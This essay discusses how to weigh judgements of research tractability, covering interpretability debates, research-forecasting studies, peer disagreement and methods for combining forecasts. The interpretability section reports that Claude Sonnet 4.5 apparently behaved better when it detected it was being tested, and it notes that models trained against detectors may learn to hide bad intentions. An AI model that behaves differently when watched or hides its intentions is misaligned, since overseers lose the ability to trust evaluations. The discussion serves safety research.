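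Independent researchers and small groups have continued the work, and they disagree with critics about how to tell whether it is succeeding. In 2025 Alex Altair, who works in the field, wrote that he found it hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant. He thought the field already had enough information about agents but did not understand it. A critic answered that most elegant mathematics never describes anything real, and that people remember the exceptions. The theory of computation, a favourite precedent, may be an unusually lucky case. Another participant replied that relativity, information theory and Turing's machines all owed a great deal to abstract thought, and that most experiments lead nowhere either. Neither side has a count of the failures, so the reference-class problem arises here too.

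The critic also suggested, more usefully, that since today's AI systems and people are both somewhat like agents, a theory of agents should describe when they behave like agents and when they don't. Shah should think the theory more useful if a theorem from the field correctly predicted something about how trained systems behave that machine learning researchers did not already know. Demski should become less confident that there is a general theory to find if AI systems became much more capable without becoming easier to describe in terms of beliefs and goals.

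The argument about deadlines depends on how fast AI is advancing and how fast theorists can work, so neither observation would settle it. The AI systems that solved many open problems in 2026 may help less in agent foundations, because much of the work there is still trying to state the problems precisely.

By the end of 2025, Ngo had become a defender of fundamental theory. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), he wrote that MIRI and a few others had at least known what progress towards understanding intelligence would feel like. He added that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer thought such progress plausible, and that he himself disagreed. Ngo is now working on his own theory of agents. His position is compatible with his 2020 restatement, which allowed for a theory of intelligence, but not one that started from a perfect reasoner.

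### Reverse-engineering a neural network

Ngo was answering a post by Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The people who train a neural network don't choose what it learns, so researchers in this field examine its weights and internal activity to find out. In the post, Nanda's team retreated from its goal of reverse-engineering networks completely. It now intended to work on specific safety problems and measure its progress with tests on current AI systems.

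The notes to Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, already describe a more modest hope, so this was not a sudden change of mind. According to the notes, picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they also used other safety methods.

Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Networks represent more concepts than they have units, so a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. When researchers switch off one part to see what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.

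The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. The rewriting loses information, and enlarging the dictionary did not remove the error. The team had measured its progress by the size of the error, but later realised that it didn't know how small the error needed to be. It learned more from a failed prediction. The researchers had expected classifiers built from dictionary entries to cope better with unfamiliar data, but for the most part they did not.

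Another team's success supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model could detect that it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this detection, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. They got the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the pattern might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

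Four days after Nanda's team published its statement, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal opinion, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal that many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argued that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when AI systems change.

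Gao thought progress had been good. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's group could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and units.

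The comparison unfairly favours the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges. His group trained new networks designed to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. He thinks it should be possible to extend the method to existing networks. He also reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding devised so far. Gao takes this as a sign that the field can still measure improvement, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the field is far from understanding neural networks.

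### What the results of 2026 show

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops mathematical methods for explaining neural networks, published a much stricter test. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), each trained on a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. An argument counts as an explanation only if it starts from the network's weights and estimates how often the network is right. ARC compares this estimate with one made by running the network on random examples and counting the errors.

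The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. A correct network would change its answer on the line x₀ = x₁. ARC used the weights to show that this network changes its answer on a very slightly different line, so it is wrong only in the thin wedges between the two lines. These wedges make up about one part in 13,000 of the plane. Estimating the error rate as accurately by testing the network on random examples would take tens of thousands of them.

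ARC more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters. It also worked hard on one with 432, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found units that track the largest number so far, but could not use this to produce an estimate as good as one from random testing. It would consider doing so a major breakthrough. Several readers also tried to explain the network. One found a formula that closely matched the activity of four units, but said it was far from a complete explanation.

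Later in the spring, researchers at the company Goodfire reported on a network about 150,000 times larger. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a language model with 67 million parameters and took apart the 28 million that do not simply encode words. They wrote each matrix of weights W approximately as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

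where each piece looks for one pattern, v, in its input and adds another pattern, u, to its output. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input. The model's output also had to stay nearly the same when an adversary removed the worst possible combination of the others. Many of the pieces turned out to have roles that people could recognise. As a demonstration, the researchers edited some by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions, in the way they intended.

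Goodfire's announcement of the work describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter doubted this, because the method looks for pieces that matter only rarely, while the machinery behind deception might be active most of the time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the largest models. It makes the ambitious method more practical by recovering only the pieces that handle a chosen kind of data, which gives up completeness. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves note that one first has to accept that large networks contain separate mechanisms at all.

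ARC and Goodfire are therefore using different standards. By ARC's standard, the largest network anyone there understands has 32 parameters. Goodfire has taken apart nearly 900,000 times as many parameters, but has not shown that it can calculate how often the model will be right. To score a forecast that researchers will "fully understand" a large language model by some date, someone would have to choose between such standards.

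*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress by a standard like ARC's. Its method does better than random testing on wide networks with random weights. But the paper names trained networks as a key challenge, and suggests that explaining them would probably require a record of how they learned. Random networks lack the structure that training creates, much as Presburger's arithmetic lacks multiplication, and that structure is the main thing researchers want to explain.

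### Where the two sides differ

Nanda and Gao disagree less about tractability than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious aim would succeed with more time and investment, and Gao says that full understanding might not be possible. A commenter on Gao's post was more pessimistic than either. The commenter argued that to be certain of the answer to even one question about a network, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it could change the answer, and that there is too much detail for anyone to do that. This is a good argument that perfect certainty is out of reach, but it is weaker against a standard like ARC's, which requires only an accurate estimate.

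The two sides disagree more about usefulness. Nanda's team thinks that partial understanding is often enough, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Supporters of the ambitious aim reply that methods relying on partial understanding may fail when they matter most. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad intentions, the model may have learned to hide them. Hiding them would be harder if developers had a complete account of the network.

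The dispute is also about time frames. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful in the next two to five, in case AI that matches people at most tasks arrives by then. One supporter of the ambitious aim thought the time frame was the main point in dispute, and would call an approach promising if it could become useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited now.

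Ngo objected to working backwards from a deadline, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both claims could be true, because a few breakthroughs might still matter more than all the small improvements together. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", but there is no outcome yet, because only one team has changed its plans and others are still working on the original aim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of the field's six current directions.

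Nanda's team says it would change its mind about usefulness if a complicated method demonstrably did better than simple ones on an important task. A good test would be a current model with a hidden goal that investigators cannot find by questioning it, reading its reasoning or examining patterns in its activity. If they could find the goal by taking apart the model's weights, they would have shown that the ambitious approach is useful. Goodfire's edit is a small step in this direction, but it was made on a model far less capable than the ones that worry people.

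Gao thinks his group's line of work could next lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model with about 117 million parameters. If explanations of simple behaviours were as large and tangled as they were in 2022, even in networks of that size designed to be easy to interpret, he should lower his estimate of tractability. If researchers succeeded but took ten years, he would have been right about tractability, but Nanda's team could still have been right to work on something else.

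## How to weigh rival judgements of tractability

Nanda's team and Gao disagree about which kind of interpretability to pursue, though they have much the same evidence about neural networks and have both published their reasons. A student choosing between their approaches can't wait ten years to see who was right, but could start by asking how well researchers predict results that come soon enough to check.

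### Forecasts with known outcomes

In the early 2010s, a large group of psychologists repeated published experiments to check the results. Anna Dreber and her colleagues gave other researchers $100 each to trade contracts on 41 of these experiments. A contract paid $1 if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, so a price of 70 cents implied a chance of about 70 percent. Dreber's team reported in 2015 that the final price was on the correct side of 50 cents for 29 experiments, or 71 percent. Only 16 of the 41 results (39 percent) held up, so betting against every experiment would have been right 61 percent of the time. The average price was about 55 cents, so the traders were also too optimistic.

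In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues combined data from four projects in which traders bet on whether published findings would replicate. About half of the 103 findings did, and market prices predicted the result correctly about 73 percent of the time. The traders had also answered a survey before the markets opened, and their average answers matched the outcomes almost as closely as the prices did, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging many informed opinions rather than from betting.

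Grant reviewers have a harder task because the research hasn't been done yet. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that panels of scientists had scored one standard deviation worse led to 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. The pattern held among applicants with similar publication records, so the panels were not just rewarding famous names.

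Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall disputed the practical value of this result in 2016. The NIH rejects most applications, so its panels mainly need to tell good applications from slightly better ones. Fang and his co-authors reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent and found that the scores were a poor predictor of the grants' productivity.

Both findings can be true. If one standard deviation in citations is a factor of three, a trend of 15 percent means that the better-scored of two grants gets more citations only about 55 percent of the time. Neither study can show what the rejected applicants would have achieved, and citations measure attention more directly than they measure progress towards an aim.

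Kris Willis, a former NIH official, looked at what scientists do instead of what they predict. In *Making Our Own Luck*, Willis describes sorting about 18 million biomedical papers into 50,000 topics and studying 21 that led to major prizes. A burst of influential papers on a new, fast-changing topic preceded each breakthrough. Willis's team then searched the records for 1994 to 1997 and found 18 such bursts, 17 of which they could trace to a later breakthrough. The exception was a class of painkillers that includes Vioxx, which its maker withdrew because of heart risks.

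This success rate is probably too high, because the team knew the later history when it decided what counted as a breakthrough. Scientists also flock to topics that later disappoint them, and string theory, for example, would probably have produced a similar burst after 1984. Willis proposes a better test, which is to find about 30 recent bursts, give strong funding to a random half and compare the two groups after five and ten years.

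### What language models can foresee

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared how well specialists in language processing and a language model could pick which of two competing ideas from published AI papers had done better on a set of standard tests. The specialists were right 49 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. The model, which the team had trained on earlier pairs, was right 64 percent of the time on the same questions.

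Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea whichever one came first, so random guessing would score 25 percent. A small model trained on most of the pairs scored 77 percent on the rest, while GPT-5, without this training, scored 61 percent. On pairs from other subjects, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, both scored about 46 percent, so the small model's advantage did not extend beyond the field it had trained on.

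Some of the model's skill on these tests may come from recognising which idea is newer rather than from judgement, since newer methods usually beat older ones. In one version's output, the reason given for a choice was often that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances. The best, GPT-5.4, picked the method behind an advance from four options 79 percent of the time. But no model was right more than 53 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. The models' average predicted dates were between 5 and 36 months too late.

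One of GPT-5.4's mistakes shows how hard it is to choose a base rate. It rejected a true claim about opioid drugs, partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. These questions came from published discoveries, and about 43 percent of the claims were true, so the low base rate that makes sense for specific claims in general did not apply.

Judging whole research proposals is closer to what a funder does. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. From these scores they selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one proposal. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preference 77 percent of the time. The best model they tested agreed 60 percent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

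Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with the researchers, not whether they are right. Before the selection, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers outside that person's discussion pair shared the preference only 53 percent of the time. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

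Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design one experiment after another. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the 95 percent interval for this advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. A good experimenter can correct a wrong guess within hours, but someone who joins a foundational program may not discover a mistake for decades.

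### Why skill at quick questions may not carry over

Mule and colleagues trained their model on more than 10,000 resolved cases. Nobody has close to that many for foundational programs, or even enough to check a person's skill at forecasting them. It usually takes about 40 resolved forecasts to distinguish someone who is right 70 percent of the time from someone who is guessing. A researcher can make that many forecasts about replications in a year, but will follow only a few foundational programs to the end.

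Long delays create another problem for markets. If money can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract that will certainly pay $1 in thirty years is worth 23 cents today. Unless the market pays interest on traders' money, its price will understate the chance of success. Traders must also agree on what success means, and the members of a program may change its aim during those thirty years.

Averaging judgements of a single program may also help less than averaging many people's forecasts of many replications, where some of the mistakes cancel out. People judging one program may all make the same mistake, as Hilbert's followers did when they assumed that their substitution method would always stop.

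The results for short-range questions give no grounds for trusting one specialist's unaided judgement of what a program will achieve. Long-range questions may be easier in some respects, however. In 1925 von Neumann had good reason to doubt that a general decision procedure existed, although he couldn't have said which special case his colleagues would solve next.

### When equals disagree

Suppose one researcher gives a program a 60 percent chance of reaching its aim and another gives it 5 percent. They have the same evidence, and before this dispute each considered the other an equally good judge. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and disagree about how peers should respond when they learn of each other's estimates.

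On the equal-weight view, two equally reliable people who disagree should each give the other's judgement as much weight as their own. Adam Elga's 2007 paper *Reflection and Disagreement* defends this view. In his example, two friends with equally good eyesight watch the close finish of a horse race and name different winners. If one of them always sided with herself in such disputes, she would come to believe that she had been right in most of them. She could then conclude that she had the better eyesight, without having checked any of the results. Elga thinks this is absurd, so she should not have sided with herself.

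David Christensen gave another example the same year. Two friends work out one person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They know they are about equally reliable, so both should be less confident in their answers until they have checked the sum. But they don't have to take every answer seriously. If one friend's answer is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that the calculation is wrong.

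Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance of success. One researcher reasons well and says 20, and the other reasons badly and says 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 percent, and on the equal-weight view they are equally reasonable, even though their evidence still supports 20. In 2005 Kelly argued that the person who reasoned well may stand firm. By 2010 he had accepted that the disagreement is itself some evidence, which each person should add to the original evidence, and that the opinions of enough independent peers who disagree can outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence.

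This dispute matters less when people can state and check their reasons. When Bernays and von Neumann disagreed about Ackermann's consistency proof, von Neumann could point to the gap, so nobody needed to average their opinions. Kelly's view suits such cases. An intuition about tractability comes with no argument for others to inspect, so they have little to judge it by except the track record of the person who holds it. The equal-weight view is more persuasive for these intuitions, at least to an outsider.

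It is hard to apply, though, because people in a long dispute seldom regard one another as peers. In Elga's example, two people disagree about abortion, and each thinks the other is also mistaken about many related moral questions. Each therefore has some reason to consider the other a worse judge. Agent foundations researchers and their critics could say the same about each other's views on theory, experiments and the future of AI. Christensen answers that a person should assess the other's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Old forecasts on questions that have since been settled would allow this, and the polls of complexity theorists contain some.

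Before averaging anything, the two researchers should find out why they disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
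| One person did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text, or doubt about how far the proposal answered the question | 11% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can clear up a misreading or show that the researchers disagree about importance, in which case averaging their probabilities would not address the disagreement. But discussion did not reliably increase the researchers' agreement with others who had not heard it. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 49 percent after. Among people who said they were strongly confident, it rose from 59 to 68 percent, but with only 76 and 65 comparisons, the rise could be due to chance.

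If the two researchers give equal weight to each other's forecasts, they could both settle on about a 30 percent chance of success and still join different programs, as Kitcher's division of labour may require.

### Optimists join

The members of a program are a biased sample of the people who have considered it. Suppose a program has a 20 percent chance of success, and researchers' estimates scatter around that figure, with about two-thirds between 8 and 40 percent. If only those who put the chance above 40 percent join, about one researcher in six will join, and the typical member will put the chance at about 50 percent. Joining selects the people whose errors were on the high side, even though nobody in this example is biased or dishonest.

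In practice the selection for optimism is weaker, because people also join a program for its by-products, jobs or colleagues they like. Members may also know things that outsiders don't. But a newcomer who asks only members is likely to get too high an estimate, and asking more members won't correct it. Published critics are biased in the other direction, since people who think a program has a modest but reasonable chance rarely write essays against it. The most useful people to ask may be those who seriously considered joining but went elsewhere, though they are hard to find.

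The same reasoning gives McDermott's rejection of logic-based AI extra weight, because he had been selected for believing in it.

### How much more do insiders know?

One participant in an online forum discussion guessed that people working on an approach usually have less than one bit of advantage over other informed experts in judging whether it will succeed, unless they have private information such as the result of a crucial experiment. The participant called this the weakest of several beliefs and said that anecdotes might be enough to change it.

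The claim can be interpreted to mean that an insider's extra knowledge changes the odds by less than a factor of two. If informed outsiders give a program a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, one bit of evidence in its favour doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or 9.5 percent. An insider who says 60 percent is claiming nearly five bits. If the forum estimate is right, most of that confidence is unjustified.

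The claim is true but uninteresting if "bit" is used in its other sense, from information theory. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit of information on average. Even someone who knew the outcome would therefore have an average advantage of at most one bit, and only about half a bit for a program with a 10 percent chance of success.

Another participant objected that a researcher's confidence in their own approach is the wrong thing to examine. On this view, the best researchers stand out because they can explain in detail why other approaches won't work, and they have many bits of advantage over their competitors. The objection is partly about how well researchers can pick the successful approach from many, whereas the original claim was about whether a single approach will work. Picking the one successful approach out of sixteen equally likely ones takes four bits.

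The evidence for this objection came from private conversations with very successful researchers, so it is subject to hindsight and survivorship bias. The participant who made the original claim suspected that researchers who fail are, on average, almost as confident beforehand as those who succeed.

Williams gave SETH a 25 percent chance of being true. If 90 percent was typical of his colleagues, he was claiming an advantage of nearly five bits over them, and he turned out to be right. This one case shows that an insider's large disagreement with other experts can be justified, but not how often it is.

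### Combining two forecasts

A funder who has only the estimates of 60 and 5 percent may need to combine them into a single number. The plain average is 32.5 percent. Another method averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 3/2 and 1/19, and their natural logarithms are 0.41 and −2.94. The average of these logarithms is −1.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 22 percent.

The methods differ most when someone gives an extreme forecast. If the sceptic said 0.1 percent instead of 5, the plain average would fall only to 30 percent, but the log-odds average would fall to less than 4 percent. Averaging log-odds is sensible if the sceptic has a strong reason, such as a barrier result, and risky if the sceptic picks tiny numbers carelessly.

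Neither method accounts for the evidence behind the two forecasts. Suppose both researchers started from a base rate of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and then studied separate evidence. The optimist's evidence multiplied the odds by 13.5, and the sceptic's multiplied them by about 0.47. Someone with both sets of evidence should apply both factors, which gives about 42 percent. If the researchers studied the same evidence and interpreted it differently, multiplying the factors would count that evidence twice. The funder therefore needs to know what evidence each forecast is based on, as well as the number.

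The exact probability often doesn't affect the decision. If the program is worth funding at any chance of success above 10 percent, then estimates of 22, 32.5 and 42 percent all justify funding it, while the sceptic's own estimate does not.

A milestone can tell the funder more. Suppose the researchers agree that the program will reach a certain milestone within two years with a chance of 0.8 if it is tractable, meaning here that it will eventually reach its aim, and 0.3 if it is not. If it reaches the milestone, Bayes' rule raises the optimist's estimate to

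0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

The same calculation gives the other figures for the two researchers, which can then be averaged in either way:

| | Now | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 32.5% | 46% | 16% |
| Log-odds average | 22% | 43% | 7% |

The plain average gives different answers depending on whether the funder averages before or after updating. A funder who started from the average of 32.5 percent and applied Bayes' rule to the milestone's success would get 56 percent, whereas averaging the two updated forecasts gives 46 percent. The gap arises because the milestone is also evidence about whom to trust. The optimist gave the milestone a 60 percent chance (the denominator in the formula above) and the sceptic gave it 32.5 percent, so after a success, a funder who had trusted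 them equally should shift the weights to about 65 and 35 percent. The weighted average of the updated forecasts is then 56 percent. Averaging log-odds gives the same answer before or after the update, which is one reason some statisticians prefer it.

The researchers still disagree widely after one success, but several could resolve the disagreement. Suppose there are three such milestones, each independent of the others given whether the program is tractable. Reaching all three would raise the sceptic's estimate to 50 percent, while missing all three would lower the optimist's to about 3 percent. Neither has to concede anything now, because they have already agreed on what would change their minds.

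That agreement is the difficult part. If the sceptic thinks even an intractable program would have a 0.7 chance of reaching the milestone, success raises the sceptic's estimate of tractability only from 5 to 5.7 percent. Solving the easy fragments of the decision problem in the 1920s was a milestone of this kind. The researchers should look for a result that the optimist expects and the sceptic does not. Members of a program have a reason to propose milestones they are sure to reach, so a critic should help choose the milestones.

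### Possible at all, and possible this way

The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan suggest splitting a forecast into two parts. As Wu and Dworkin (2023) explain in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, the chance of success is

P(the outcome is possible) × P(the proposed method achieves it, if it is possible)

One example is a project to test antibodies for at least 10,000 human proteins. Nobody doubts that this can be done, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the method. By contrast, most logicians now think that the finitary consistency proof Hilbert wanted for his program cannot exist, and if they are right, no method could have produced it.

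Splitting a forecast into the chance that the aim is possible and the chance that the method achieves it if so can show where two people disagree. Suppose the optimist's 60 percent is 0.8 × 0.75. The sceptic may agree on the 0.8 but give the method only a 0.06 chance, in which case both should be willing to support other methods. Or the sceptic may accept the 0.75 but put the chance that the aim is possible at 0.07. Other methods would not help then, and the two might do better to look for an impossibility proof.

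A funder also needs to know what would happen without the money. Wu and Dworkin define a grant's contribution as the expected value with funding minus the expected value without it. Suppose an aim has a 0.8 chance of being possible and, if it is possible, researchers have a 0.75 chance of achieving it with the grant and a 0.5 chance without it. The grant then raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Subtracting the chance of success without the grant often makes a large difference for work that AI systems might soon do anyway.

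The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, tried this kind of forecasting in the autumn of 2023. It recruited twenty experts, each of whom reviewed one of five short proposals in the life sciences. The organisers and the proposers chose two milestones for each project. Reviewers estimated the chance of reaching each milestone and how much reaching it would matter to science and to society. They scored impact from 1 to 10, with each extra point meaning twice the impact. The organisers assumed that nobody else would do the work, because universities and companies usually avoid projects of this kind.

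According to *Predicting Progress* (Wu), a report on the pilot, about two-thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth exploring, apart from complaints about the proposals themselves. One said that reviewers often rate a project's impact lower when they think it is unlikely to succeed, and that asking about impact and likelihood of success separately prevents this. Others felt they were guessing, mainly because the two-page proposals contained little about methods.

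The pilot tested whether reviewers could use the procedure and had no comparison group, so it is not evidence that they forecast well. Someone reviewing a young foundational program would have even less information, because its founders may not have worked out their methods yet. The reviewer could still forecast the next year or two of work, and others could check those forecasts long before anyone knew whether the whole program had succeeded.
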